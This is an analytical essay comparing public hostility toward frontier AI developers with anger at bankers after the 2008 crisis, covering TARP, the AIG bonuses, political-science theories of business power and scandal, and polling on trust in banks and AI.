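# Public anger at AI companies compared with anger at bankers after 2008: does it lead to accountability?

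## The 2008 crisis, the AI companies and the meaning of accountability

Public hostility toward the companies that build the most capable AI systems has become a force in American politics, and commentators often compare it to the anger at bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. They usually mean the comparison as a warning. As many people remember it, those responsible for the crisis kept their money and stayed out of prison while others lost jobs and homes. If that memory is accurate, public anger achieved very little, and critics of the AI companies might expect the same. If it is only partly accurate, it matters which consequences bankers faced and whether anger had anything to do with them.

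### The crisis and the rescue

The 2008 crisis began in American housing. Lenders had traditionally turned away people with poor credit records or small down payments. In the early 2000s, according to the economist John Duca's *Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, they began to make these "subprime" loans, pool them, and sell investors securities that paid out from the borrowers' repayments. Investors thought the safer securities carried little risk, partly because holders of the riskier ones would take the first losses. While house prices rose, the arrangement looked sound, since borrowers who could not pay could sell at a profit or borrow more against the house. Once prices stopped rising, they could no longer do either. Losses mounted, the money for new subprime loans dried up, fewer people could buy, and prices fell further. *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*, by John Weinberg, reports that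 US house prices fell by more than a fifth on average between early 2007 and mid-2011.

Many financial firms had borrowed heavily to hold mortgage securities. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. A day later the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had sold guarantees against losses on such securities. The government then asked Congress for a general rescue fund. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal, 228 to 205. Members who voted no most often gave public opposition as their reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House rejects historic rescue as markets take a record dive*. Congress passed a revised bill four days after that vote.

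That law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP, with authority to spend $700 billion. In its *Final Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program*, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Treasury paid out $444 billion, at a net cost to the government of $31 billion. Most of that cost came from grants to prevent foreclosures and from aid to AIG and the car industry; the government made a profit on its other dealings with financial institutions. Taxpayers therefore did not hand the banks $700 billion and lose it all. The program was still open to complaint, because the public carried a large risk for private firms while households were getting much less help.

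Employers shed an average of 712,000 jobs a month from October 2008 to March 2009, the worst six months since 1945, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment during the 2007–2009 recession* (2011). Unemployment doubled to 10 percent. By January 2011, when the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported, about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure and another four and a half million were in foreclosure or seriously behind on their payments. Households lost $11 trillion, according to GW Today's *A Fiscal Failure* (2011).

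The commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that the public's anger was justified. It found a "systemic breakdown in accountability and ethics" and blamed bank executives, mortgage lenders, credit rating agencies, and the Federal Reserve and other regulators that did not use the powers they had. Findings that blame so many parties are hard to turn into a case against any one person.

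### The AIG bonuses

The bonuses at AIG came to stand for the unfairness of the rescue, although the sum was fairly small. In March 2009 the company paid about $168 million (early news reports had $165 million) to some 400 employees of its Financial Products unit, whose losses were the main reason AIG had needed rescuing. By then AIG had received more than $170 billion in federal help and had just posted a quarterly loss of $62 billion. PBS News Hour's *Obama Cites 'Outrage' Over AIG Bonuses* (2009) reported that President Obama asked how the company could justify "this outrage" to taxpayers.

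*Extent of Federal Agencies’ Oversight of AIG Compensation Varied* (2009), an audit by TARP's special inspector general (SIGTARP), later reconstructed the affair. The payments were retention awards, which AIG had promised in writing in early 2008, before any rescue, to stop staff leaving while the unit's losses cut into their other pay. Lawyers for AIG and for the government thought the contracts were binding. Awards ranged from $700 for a file administrator to more than $4 million for an executive vice president, and a kitchen assistant received $7,700. Officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had known about the awards in outline since the autumn of 2008. On 28 February 2009 they warned the Treasury by email that the awards would be hard to defend, but a Treasury official told the auditors that the email had raised no alarm.

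AIG's managers did not try to negotiate the awards down until after the public outcry, the congressional hearings and some well-publicised threats against employees. They then asked everyone who had received more than $100,000 to return half. By the end of August staff had pledged about $45 million and repaid a little over $19 million, roughly 11 percent of the March total. This is a rare case in which an official audit links public anger to a consequence for named individuals, though the consequence was modest. The Treasury also required AIG to repay $165 million over five years, but because the government held about 80 percent of the company, taxpayers bore much of that cost.

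### The AI companies and the complaints against them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Public hostility extends beyond these four. The economist Paul Krugman points out in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* that technology companies in general had lost the public's goodwill by 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the AI developers inherited some of their unpopularity.

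Job loss is the most familiar grievance, and the companies did much to spread it. Krugman recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Krugman thinks executives made such forecasts to impress investors and frighten other businesses into buying AI, though they may simply have believed what they said. He also complains that employers require staff to use AI and that search engines show it to people who did not ask for it.

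Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, take up land, electricity and water. Opposition to them is local and often effective. Residents and their allies blocked or delayed 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by Entrepreneur. Entrepreneur also cited parents' concern about what AI does to children. Writers, artists and publishers object that developers trained their models on copyrighted work without permission or payment.

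Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) reports that about 600 OpenAI employees sold stock worth $6.6 billion, an average of $11 million each, while other workers were hearing that AI might replace them.

The last grievance is the fear of catastrophic risk, that advanced AI could escape human control or help someone cause mass death. Some current and former employees of the developers share this fear, and an Anthropic researcher resigned over it in September 2026. Not all critics of the industry share it. The journalist Karl Bode (2026) argued in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the press's interest in doomsday misdirects attention from what he considers the deadlier problem, that American regulators no longer function.

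These complaints may share a view about who is in charge. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who described AI populism as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". People with little else in common, such as a novelist and a farmer living beside a proposed data centre, can both hold that view, though they would probably want quite different things done about it.

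### Who compares the two industries

The comparison predates the present anger at AI companies. Charlie Beckett (2018), of the London School of Economics, asked whether Facebook, Google, Amazon and their peers were repeating the bankers' mistakes. He saw both groups as clever, insular elites with cheap capital and little regulation, each wanting to repair the harm it had done according to its own principles. Beckett called the analogy "rather clumsy" and conceded that the technology companies had caused no economic collapse. At about the same time, Ana Botín, a banker at Santander, made a similar case, listing faults she thought Silicon Valley could learn from, including groupthink, short-termism and hubris. In 2023 a newspaper columnist compared the technology firms' "trust us" with the banks'.

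In August 2026, a Financial Times columnist noted that trust in financial institutions was higher than before the crash in the countries the crash hit hardest, and that technology had become "the black sheep". The column appeared in Ireland as The Irish Times' *How the finance sector redeemed itself and what tech can learn*. It credited the recovery to bankers' habits: they live in big cities among other kinds of people, sponsor art and sport, and mostly keep quiet. Punishment is not part of the explanation. If the explanation is right, an industry can outlast public anger without being held accountable for much, although the column does not test whether sponsorship and silence restored trust or people's memories just faded.

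Writing in The American Prospect in 2026, Jeff Hauser and Dylan Gyauch-Lewis argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that the Obama administration put the stability of Wall Street first, dismissed demands for accountability as "Old Testament" justice, and suffered for it in elections. They therefore want Democrats to oppose any future rescue of AI companies. They also claim that there was "only a single prosecution" for causing the crisis, but that count depends on which cases are considered to be about its causes.

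Beckett compares the culture of two elites, the Financial Times columnist compares reputations, and Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis compare how governments treat a failing industry. Because these are different comparisons, one of them could be right and the others wrong.

### Accountability, anger and control

Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct and bear a consequence for it. The consequence can take six forms, and banking has examples of all six.

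- Criminal: a court convicts someone. Charles Keating of Lincoln Savings and Loan went to jail after the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s. No comparable name attached itself to 2008, as The Fiscal Times' *They Shoulda Known! Financial Crisis was Avoidable* observed.
- Civil: someone pays to settle a lawsuit, or loses one. Angelo Mozilo, former chief executive of the mortgage lender Countrywide Financial, agreed in 2010 to a record $22.5 million fine to settle a government fraud suit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*.
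- Regulatory: the state restricts what a firm may do. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform law after the crisis, made large financial institutions write "living wills", plans for their own bankruptcy without government support.
- Electoral: voters turn on officials. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis cite the statistician Nate Silver, who concluded that Democrats in Congress who had backed releasing the second instalment of TARP money suffered for it in 2010.
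- Financial: someone loses pay or wealth. By March 2009 employees of AIG Financial Products had reportedly lost about $790 million in future pay that depended on the company's results.
- Reputational: other people think less of someone and act on it. AIG officials told the TARP auditors that the stigma on the company's name had cost it business and staff, even in divisions with no part in the losses.

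Some of these consequences did not depend on anger. The $790 million was lost because AIG's trades went bad, not because anyone set out to punish the traders. The consequences also do not always reach the people who caused the harm. Bankers do not stand for election, so voters took out their anger on politicians, and nearly half of Americans in one Pew survey wrongly believed that the bank bailout had begun under Obama.

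Anger also differs from worry and distrust, though surveys and headlines tend to treat them as the same. An angry person blames someone for a wrong and usually wants something done to them. A worried person expects harm but may not blame anyone, as when a student dreads the job market. Distrust is an expectation that someone will behave badly, and it can turn into resignation. *Outraged Americans Want AIG Bonus Money Recovered* (Lymari Morales, 2009) reports a Gallup poll that asked people whether the bonuses left them "outraged" or merely "bothered", and asked separately whether the government should act. A fifth of respondents were not outraged but still wanted the bonuses blocked or recovered, so demand for action can exceed anger. Similarly, the recovery of trust in banks does not show that people have forgiven the bankers of 2008, because they may only think that today's banks are safe.

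A second distinction is between making someone answer for past conduct and controlling what they do next. A society can do either without the other. Living wills bind large institutions whatever their record, and Weinberg describes the reforms of that period as an effort to avoid a repeat, but they did not make any executive return a bonus already paid. Mozilo's fine penalized past conduct and did nothing to stop the next reckless lender. With AI companies, which of the two people want depends on their grievance. Writers whose books went into training data object to something already done, and a court can order payment. People who fear a catastrophe want it prevented, and a law requiring safety tests could satisfy them without anyone at an AI company admitting fault or losing money.

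The question is whether public anger causes powerful people to bear consequences they would otherwise have escaped. Alternatively, those consequences may result from market losses, the strength of a prosecutor's evidence or reforms that officials would have passed anyway, with anger merely accompanying them. AIG's bonus repayments favour the first explanation, while the pay its traders lost favours the second. Researchers can use nearly two decades of records to answer the question for bankers, but most of the lawsuits, laws and elections that would help answer it for AI companies are recent or still to come.

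## Theories of when public anger affects powerful companies

Political scientists disagree about how often angry voters in a democracy get their way against powerful companies. They also disagree about why companies sometimes win, even though voters far outnumber bankers and AI executives.

An invented example helps to compare the explanations. A bank sells pension funds mortgage securities without telling them that its own traders expect the securities to fail. The funds lose $500 million, or $500 for each of a million savers. Congress then considers a rule against such sales. The rule would prevent another loss of the same size and cost the bank $100 million in profit.

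### Why business usually wins

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group with a shared interest will not necessarily act on it. Everyone in the group benefits if a campaign succeeds, including those who did nothing, and in a large group one person's help makes almost no difference. A self-interested member therefore leaves the work to others, even if the whole group agrees on the goal, unless someone compels members to contribute or rewards them separately for doing so. In a small group, one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify the effort.

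In the example, a saver who gives $50 to a campaign for the rule breaks even only if the gift raises the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points, which no $50 gift could do. The bank breaks even on $5 million of lobbying if the lobbying lowers that chance by five points. The bank therefore has the better reason to lobby, even though the savers together have five times as much at stake. The pension funds also have a reason to act, since they are few and each lost a lot. They would probably sue to get their own money back, which would help other savers less than a rule would.

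Being large can help a group organise. Pamela Oliver's *Paradox of group size* points out that women and African Americans have built much larger movements in the United States than small groups such as Armenian Americans have. A large group contains more people willing to start a campaign, and a campaign needs only some of them. Olson also limited his own claim, writing that an industry is powerful on its own affairs because it is normally the only organised force involved, but less powerful on questions that divide the whole nation.

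The political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers had got the rules they wanted in all four. He called this "quiet politics", meaning policy-making that the public does not watch. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) argues that business power goes down as political salience goes up. Salience is how much an issue matters to the average voter compared with other issues.

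On quiet issues, managers have skilled lobbyists, and legislators and reporters defer to their expertise. Managers also sit on the committees that write the rules. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, describes a Dutch committee on corporate governance that a former chief executive chaired in 1997 and that had no union members. Dutch companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations, and scholars cite it as a failure of self-regulation, but managers kept their defences against takeovers, which they had wanted most. The bank in the example would hope for a similar committee, because the rule depends on when a bank is advising a client and when it is only trading with one, and few voters have an opinion about that.

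Other research suggests that business wins mainly under certain conditions. *When and why does business lose* examined 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010 and found business less successful overall than citizen groups, although it could protect itself where few interest groups were in conflict or the European Parliament had a limited role. In the United States, Mark Smith studied more than two thousand issues on which the Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, according to American Affairs.

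Some companies have power over governments even without lobbying. Governments need credit, investment and jobs, so they avoid decisions that might cause an important firm to leave or fail. Political scientists call this structural power. A bank that is "too big to fail" is the extreme case. If officials believe that a criminal conviction would destroy the bank and its trading partners, they have a reason to accept a fine it can afford instead.

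This protection has limits, because the firms need governments too. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary made deals with German carmakers, on which its growth plans depended, but imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks. Being large and foreign did not determine how the government treated a company. In Britain, once the government had committed itself to restructuring the large banks, they stopped defending their common interests and each fought for its own.

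AI developers may now have some structural power. Culpepper told Matt Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that American politicians hesitate to regulate them partly because the economy depends heavily on AI investment. A collapse in that investment could weaken or strengthen that power. The developers would matter less to growth, but a government might fear letting one fail because they and their suppliers own stakes in one another.

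### How a dispute draws in the public

Companies lose some of these advantages when more people join the dispute. E. E. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, argued that anyone who joins a fight between two others changes it, whatever they do. The side that is winning in private therefore tries to keep the fight private, and the losing side appeals to public authority. In the example, the bank would like to settle with the pension funds confidentially. If the funds are losing, they might take their complaint to Congress, and people who lost jobs in the crash may then see it as their fight too.

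People who widen a conflict take a risk, because the newcomers bring their own aims. They also have to compete for attention, and Schattschneider thought the greatest danger to any campaign was a bigger, unrelated conflict that took its audience away. By this reasoning, a war or a dispute over immigration could help a bank that the public is angry at more than its lobbyists could.

The political scientist V. O. Key explained why politicians might respond before the public acts. Culpepper's co-author, Taeku Lee, told Grossmann that, in Key's account, politicians can read the opinions that polls regularly record, and they know what activists and organised groups want. But they cannot measure latent opinion, the views that people hold but do not act on until an event brings them out. Key wrote in 1961 that this was almost "the only type of opinion that generates much anxiety" in government.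 A senator might ignore the savers in the example for years and then, after one bad headline, worry about how many of them will vote on the issue.

Culpepper regards AI as a classic case of latent opinion, because majorities of voters on the left and right want more regulation and politicians have mostly not supplied it. Strictly, that preference is not latent, since pollsters have already measured it, but nobody knows how many people would march, donate or change their vote over it. Researchers can also explain almost any uprising afterwards by saying the opinion was latent, so the idea is useful only with some evidence of people's views from before the event.

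### The scandal theory

In *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), Culpepper and Lee combine these ideas into a theory of how corporate scandals lead to regulation. The process starts when a company breaks a law or shared norm, someone reveals it, and the media cover it heavily and disapprovingly.

The coverage creates common knowledge, meaning that people learn what the company did and know that others have learned it too. Someone who thought they were alone in their anger now has reason to expect that others share it, and a legislator can no longer assume that constituents have not noticed.

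The scandal also simplifies the issue. Political scientists call an issue "hard" if voters must work out what they think about it, and "easy" if they have a gut reaction. Rules on securities trading are a hard issue, but voters have a gut reaction to a bank cheating its clients. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) cites earlier research finding that anger makes people want an injustice corrected and makes them less inclined to look for competing information. In the paper's own experiment, conducted in four countries, people who read about a Facebook scandal were angrier and more supportive of regulating technology companies than people who read a neutral business article.

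In this theory, anger then opens a window of opportunity, a short period when a blocked reform can pass. A policy entrepreneur, someone who has a reform ready and keeps pushing for it, has to use the window. An angry mob is "insufficient" without such people, Lee said in Simon's *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy*.

European privacy law shows how much timing can matter. According to Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), the member of the European Parliament in charge of a data protection bill complained on 2 June 2013 that it had attracted more than 3,000 amendments, mostly from outside the EU. Four days later, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance and the technology companies' part in it. The following March, the Parliament passed the bill with ten votes against. The United States had no such bill under way when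 the scandal broke. The Obama administration eventually produced one, but Culpepper told Grossmann that officials had weakened it in consultation with the companies and that it never became law.

In the bank example, the scandal might begin with leaked emails in which traders mock the securities they are selling. Legislators who would have quietly voted for an exemption now do not want to defend the bank on television, even if they still think the rule is bad. Culpepper and Lee developed the theory from a similar case, a 2010 Senate hearing on Goldman Sachs that preceded the Dodd-Frank Act.

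The theory is mainly about regulation and much less about punishment. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Culpepper and Lee still count FTX as a failure because the regulation reformers wanted did not follow. Someone who cares most about punishing culprits might count it as a success.

### The choice of cases

One objection to the theory is that its supporting cases were chosen because reform followed. A researcher who starts from famous reforms will often find a scandal before them, but will not learn how many scandals led to no reform.

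Culpepper and Lee reply that their book includes failures. Besides FTX, they discuss the revelation in 2015 that Exxon's own scientists had modelled global warming accurately decades earlier. They argue that it had little effect on American climate policy because climate was already an easy issue, on which Republicans and Democrats had made up their minds. They also discuss a petrochemical company's damage to a historically Black town in Louisiana, where they think racial division limited sympathy. Lee told Grossmann that the book was "possibilistic", meaning that it covers how reform can happen, not how often it does. He conceded that the average effect across all scandals might be small and not especially positive.

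That reply supports a modest claim, that scandals sometimes make reform possible, but it does not help much in predicting the next one. FTX had a clear villain and involved a hard issue, since more than 70 percent of respondents said they knew little about cryptocurrency, so the theory would have predicted similar reactions from Democrats and Republicans. Instead, Prospect reports, 31 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. Culpepper and Lee attribute the gap largely to partisan media, which told different stories about the cause. That may be right, but one can check for such differences only after the coverage has appeared. Culpepper and colleagues also do not try to explain which revelations become scandals.

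The theory may describe a media system that is disappearing. Prospect objects that its most compelling examples are at least ten years old. This is slightly unfair, because California passed its privacy law after a Facebook scandal in 2018. Karpf, in *Book review billionaire backlash*, worries that billionaires now own many of the outlets that would have to publicise the next scandal. The book acknowledges this problem, but Karpf found its remedies halfhearted.

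### Fading attention and missing culprits

Even a successful campaign holds public attention for a limited time. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups know about a problem. The public then discovers it with alarm and great confidence that society can solve it. Next, people realise that a solution would take money and require them to give up some benefits. Their interest then gradually declines. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention, although agencies and programmes created earlier may continue to work on it.

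The turning point for the bank would come when its lobbyists persuaded people that the rule would make mortgages more expensive. It might come for AI developers when people who dislike the companies consider giving up tools they use at work.

The evidence supports Downs only in part. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Hogwood and a colleague, 1985) used changes in US federal organisations to measure government activity and found that it peaked during or just after the peak of public concern, which fits the idea of a short window for action. But Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* found that Americans kept supporting environmental protection after they had largely stopped naming pollution among the country's biggest problems.

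Reformers can prepare for the decline in public anger. After technology companies began to undermine California's 2018 privacy law, its chief promoter, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart, put a stronger version to voters in 2020. It passed with about 56 percent of the vote and let legislators strengthen the law but not weaken it. Culpepper expects most reforms to lack such protection. In *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, he told Justin Kempf (2026) that governments almost inevitably over-regulate after a scandal and then roll back some of the rules.

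Anger is also a poor way to identify who is responsible when many people contributed to a harm, a difficulty political theorists call the problem of many hands. In the bank example, traders doubted the securities, salespeople sold them, lawyers approved the documents, a rating agency called them safe and the pension funds did not look closely. Each can blame the others. The public may blame the chief executive, who perhaps knew least, and a prosecutor would still have to prove what that person knew. Culpepper told Kempf that people may blame a whole sector when individual wrongdoing is hard to identify.

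If an AI developer hid a failed safety test, the case would fit the scandal theory well, because there would be a secret, a culprit and a document. Job losses fit it badly, because executives predicted them openly and thousands of employers would make the decisions to cut jobs. Culpepper thinks a safety failure or a financial crash is at least as likely as job losses to set off an AI scandal.

### What the accounts predict

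Several of these theories could be true at once, but they predict different patterns of reform and prosecution. If reforms came soon after revelations, even when the financial damage was old, that would favour the scandal theory over the view that governments respond to losses. If prosecutors pursued small banks but spared large ones with similar evidence against them, that would favour the structural power theory over the problem of many hands.

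| Account | Timing | Target | Type of consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action | When a small group has large losses, whatever the public mood | The company that harmed the group | Civil: lawsuits and settlements |
| Quiet politics | While voters are watching; companies regain ground afterwards | The industry under scrutiny | Regulatory |
| Structural power | Late, or after the firm stops being essential | Smaller or less essential firms | Fines that large firms can survive |
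| Wider conflict and latent opinion | When outsiders join, unless a bigger conflict intervenes | Politicians as well as companies | Electoral, or regulation to avoid electoral losses |
| Scandal theory | Within about a year of a revelation, if a reform is ready | The exposed company and its industry | Regulatory, with or without punishment |
| Issue-attention cycle | During or just after peak concern | The problem the public has just discovered | New agencies and rules, with little added later |
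| Many hands | Slow, except where records implicate one person | Well-known figures or a whole sector | Reputational; criminal mainly in simple frauds |

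## Opinion surveys: how angry people were, and for how long

Several of the theories above depend on how long the public stays angry. Gallup has asked Americans about their confidence in banks since 1979, so there is a long record for bankers. Confidence is an imperfect measure of anger, because people also lose confidence when they fear that a bank will fail. Pollsters have asked about anger itself much less often.

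### American confidence in banks

Gallup reads people a list of institutions and asks whether they have "a great deal, quite a lot, some, or very little" confidence in each. It counts the first two answers as confidence. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,001 adults, lists the results back to 1998. The share with confidence in banks was 53 percent in 2004, 41 percent in June 2007 and 32 percent in June 2008. It dropped to 22 percent in 2009 and reached its low of 21 percent in 2012. It has never returned to 41 percent, and in June 2026 it was 28 percent.

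Americans lost confidence in most other institutions too, so their low confidence in banks may not reflect almost two decades of grievance against bankers. A fairer test compares banks with the average of the 14 institutions, including banks, that Gallup has rated every year since 1993. The averages below come from the yearly figures in Gallup's table.

| Year | Confidence in banks (%) | Average of 14 institutions (%) | Difference (points) |
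|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 53 | 43 | +10 |
| 2007 | 41 | 32 | +9 |
| 2008 (June) | 32 | 33 | −1 |
| 2009 | 22 | 36 | −14 |
| 2012 | 21 | 34 | −13 |
| 2016 | 27 | 32 | −5 |
| 2020 | 38 | 36 | +2 |
| 2026 | 28 | 27 | +1 |

Between 2004 and 2007, confidence in banks fell about as much as confidence in other institutions. Over the next two years, it went from nine points above the average to fourteen below. Nearly half of that relative loss had happened by June 2008, three months before Lehman Brothers failed, so neither TARP nor the AIG bonuses can explain that part. The gap was still wide in 2012 and had closed by 2020. On this evidence, Americans singled out banks for roughly a decade. Since 2012, confidence in banks has risen by seven points and the average has fallen by seven, so half of the banks' relative recovery comes from falling confidence in other institutions. The latest poll has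 a margin of error of four points, so the small differences in the last two rows could be chance.

Many Americans were lukewarm about banks, even in the years after 2008. In 2014, 43 percent had "some" confidence in banks, and 30 percent had very little or none (Riffkin, *In U.S., Confidence in Banks Remains Low*, 2014).

Confidence in banks had fallen similarly before. It was 30 percent in October 1991, during a recession and after the savings and loan crisis, according to a June 2008 Gallup report. It was back to 40 percent by 1998 and 53 percent by 2004. The jail sentences of that period, such as Charles Keating's, and economic growth for most of the 1990s could both help explain the stronger recovery, but the poll data can't show how much each contributed.

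### Outrage, blame and the demand for action

Gallup polled people about the AIG bonuses at the height of the news coverage, so the poll can't show how long their outrage lasted. A fifth of respondents wanted action but weren't outraged. If many people are like them, support for punishing a company could last longer than the anger that got politicians' attention.

Blame is harder to measure than anger, and people can get it wrong. President George W. Bush signed the TARP law, but many Americans thought the bailout had begun under Obama, so their anger could lead them to punish politicians who had not started it.

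Demand for stricter rules lasted for years. In January 2013 the opinion research firm GlobeScan (2013) reported that in every developed country it polled, more people disrespected banks than respected them, and opinion clearly favoured tighter regulation. In Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya, respect for banks was high and fewer people thought regulation was too weak.

### The countries hit hardest

The same contrast appears in the Gallup World Poll, a separate set of surveys in more than 140 countries. Gallup's *Trust in Banks Recovers Nearly 20 Years After Crisis* (2026) follows the 25 countries with the largest financial losses, which Gallup identified by falls in stock-market value relative to GDP and by shrinking economies. In the median country of this group, 57 percent of people expressed confidence in banks and financial institutions before the crisis. The median fell to 40 percent in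 2009 and 37 percent in 2012, then rose to 56 percent by 2020 and 63 percent in 2025. In the rest of the world, confidence rose between 2008 and 2011.

The low point came four years after Lehman because Europe had a second crisis, in which several governments struggled with their debts and their banks. In 2012 confidence was below 30 percent in seven European Union countries, according to Gallup (2013). Late that year, Spain's government asked for European money to prop up banks. Gallup (2014) found that trust there fell to 11 percent in May 2013 and 9 percent in 2014, even though Spain had by then left its bailout programme. Trust fell even in Austria, Luxembourg and Slovakia, where banking systems had received no bailouts, according to Gallup.

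The median hides differences among the 25 countries. Confidence in 2025 was at least five points higher than before the crash in eight of them and at least five points lower in nine. Ireland had the largest one-year fall that Gallup has recorded anywhere, 43 points between 2008 and 2009. Confidence there was 13 percent in 2011 and has since risen to 64 percent.

The United States is among the nine countries where trust in banks has not recovered. About 62 percent of Americans now say they trust banks, down from 76 percent before the crash, according to EMARKETER's *Trust in banking is an uphill battle, per Gallup* (2026). The 62 percent comes from Gallup's World Poll, which asks for a yes or no. Gallup's American poll, which offers a middle option, gives a figure of 28 percent, with another 44 percent choosing "some" confidence. The two results agree if about three-quarters of that middle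 group would answer yes to a yes-or-no question. Neither figure alone shows whether Americans have forgiven the banks, because each depends heavily on the format of the question.

Gallup is cautious about why trust returned. Many of the hardest-hit countries made banks hold more capital and supervised them more closely, but confidence in banks also rose closely in line with how comfortably people said they could live on their income. Gallup does not consider whether punishing bankers helped. The Irish Times columnist who credited sponsorship and silence also wrote that societies let their hostility lapse partly because too much of cultural and sporting life depended on financial firms' money. The household income explanation has better evidence, though only a correlation. If it is right, people stopped resenting banks when their own finances improved, regardless of whether bankers had been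 punished.

### How opinion of AI has changed

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.

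Opinion was still getting worse on other questions. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in December 2026, 52 percent considered AI bad for humanity, up from 47 percent in August, according to Lenta.ru's *Больше половины американцев назвали ИИ вредным для человечества* (2026), which mentions recent failures in American transport and banking systems as background. Only 13 percent in the same poll saw a positive effect on society, according to Newpost.gr's *ΗΠΑ* (2026). Pew's survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026 found that more people worried AI was moving too fast, and that expectations of harm to the environment and to schools had risen sharply,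 as Park reported in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (2026).

Pew's steady 52 percent and Quinnipiac's rise can both be right. Someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is alarmed now gives Pew the same answer both times. Pew also offers a middle option, which 37 percent of respondents chose in June. And Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Quinnipiac asks what they think it will do.

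Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that chose their respondents at random. More people were negative than positive about AI in all five. NBC News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) is the exception, with an almost even split.

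| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Question about AI | Negative (%) | Positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | 27 February–3 March | Negative or positive feelings | 46 | 26 |
| NBC News | 27 February–3 March | Do risks outweigh benefits, or the reverse? | 57 | 34 |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | More harm or more good | 55 | 34 |
| Pew | 22–28 June | More concerned or more excited | 52 | 9 |
| Navigator Research | 1–5 October | Unfavourable or favourable view | 45 | 46 |
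| Ipsos | 9–13 October | Bad or good for society | 57 | 42 |

Negative answers range from 45 to 57 percent across the polls, and positive answers from 9 to 46 percent. Pollsters therefore agree fairly well on how many Americans dislike AI, and differ mainly in how they count people with mixed feelings. A month earlier, Navigator had found 42 percent favourable and 51 percent unfavourable, so its October figures may reflect chance as much as a change in opinion.

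The NBC result attracted attention because AI ranked near the bottom of the subjects in the poll. AI's net rating was minus 20, and only the Democratic Party (minus 22) and Iran (minus 53) rated worse, according to Fortune (2026). That ranking depends on which other subjects the pollsters included.

People agree more about the speed of AI development. In October 2026, 64 percent of Americans thought it was too fast, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which Bull reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances.

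Most of these polls measure worry, not blame. This is true of even the bleakest figures about young people. A Gallup survey cited in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) found that only 18 percent of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI, but someone can lack hope without being angry. They can also be angry at a teacher or employer who makes them use AI without having any view of OpenAI.

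### The technology, the companies and their leaders

Hostility to a technology matters for accountability only if people direct it at someone who could be held responsible. Gallup measures confidence in "large technology companies", a much wider group than frontier AI developers. Confidence in them fell from 32 percent in 2020 to 20 percent in June 2026. The share of people with very little or no confidence rose from 32 to 41 percent in a single year. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* found no such surge for any other institution.

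Confidence in technology companies has fallen to 20 percent, about as low as confidence in banks in 2012, when it was 21 percent. However, Americans now have less confidence in institutions generally. Technology companies are seven points below the current average for the 14 institutions, while banks in 2012 were thirteen points below the average at the time. By that measure, Americans have singled out technology companies about half as much as they did banks. But 41 percent have little or no confidence in technology companies, well above the 30 percent who said the same of banks in 2014.

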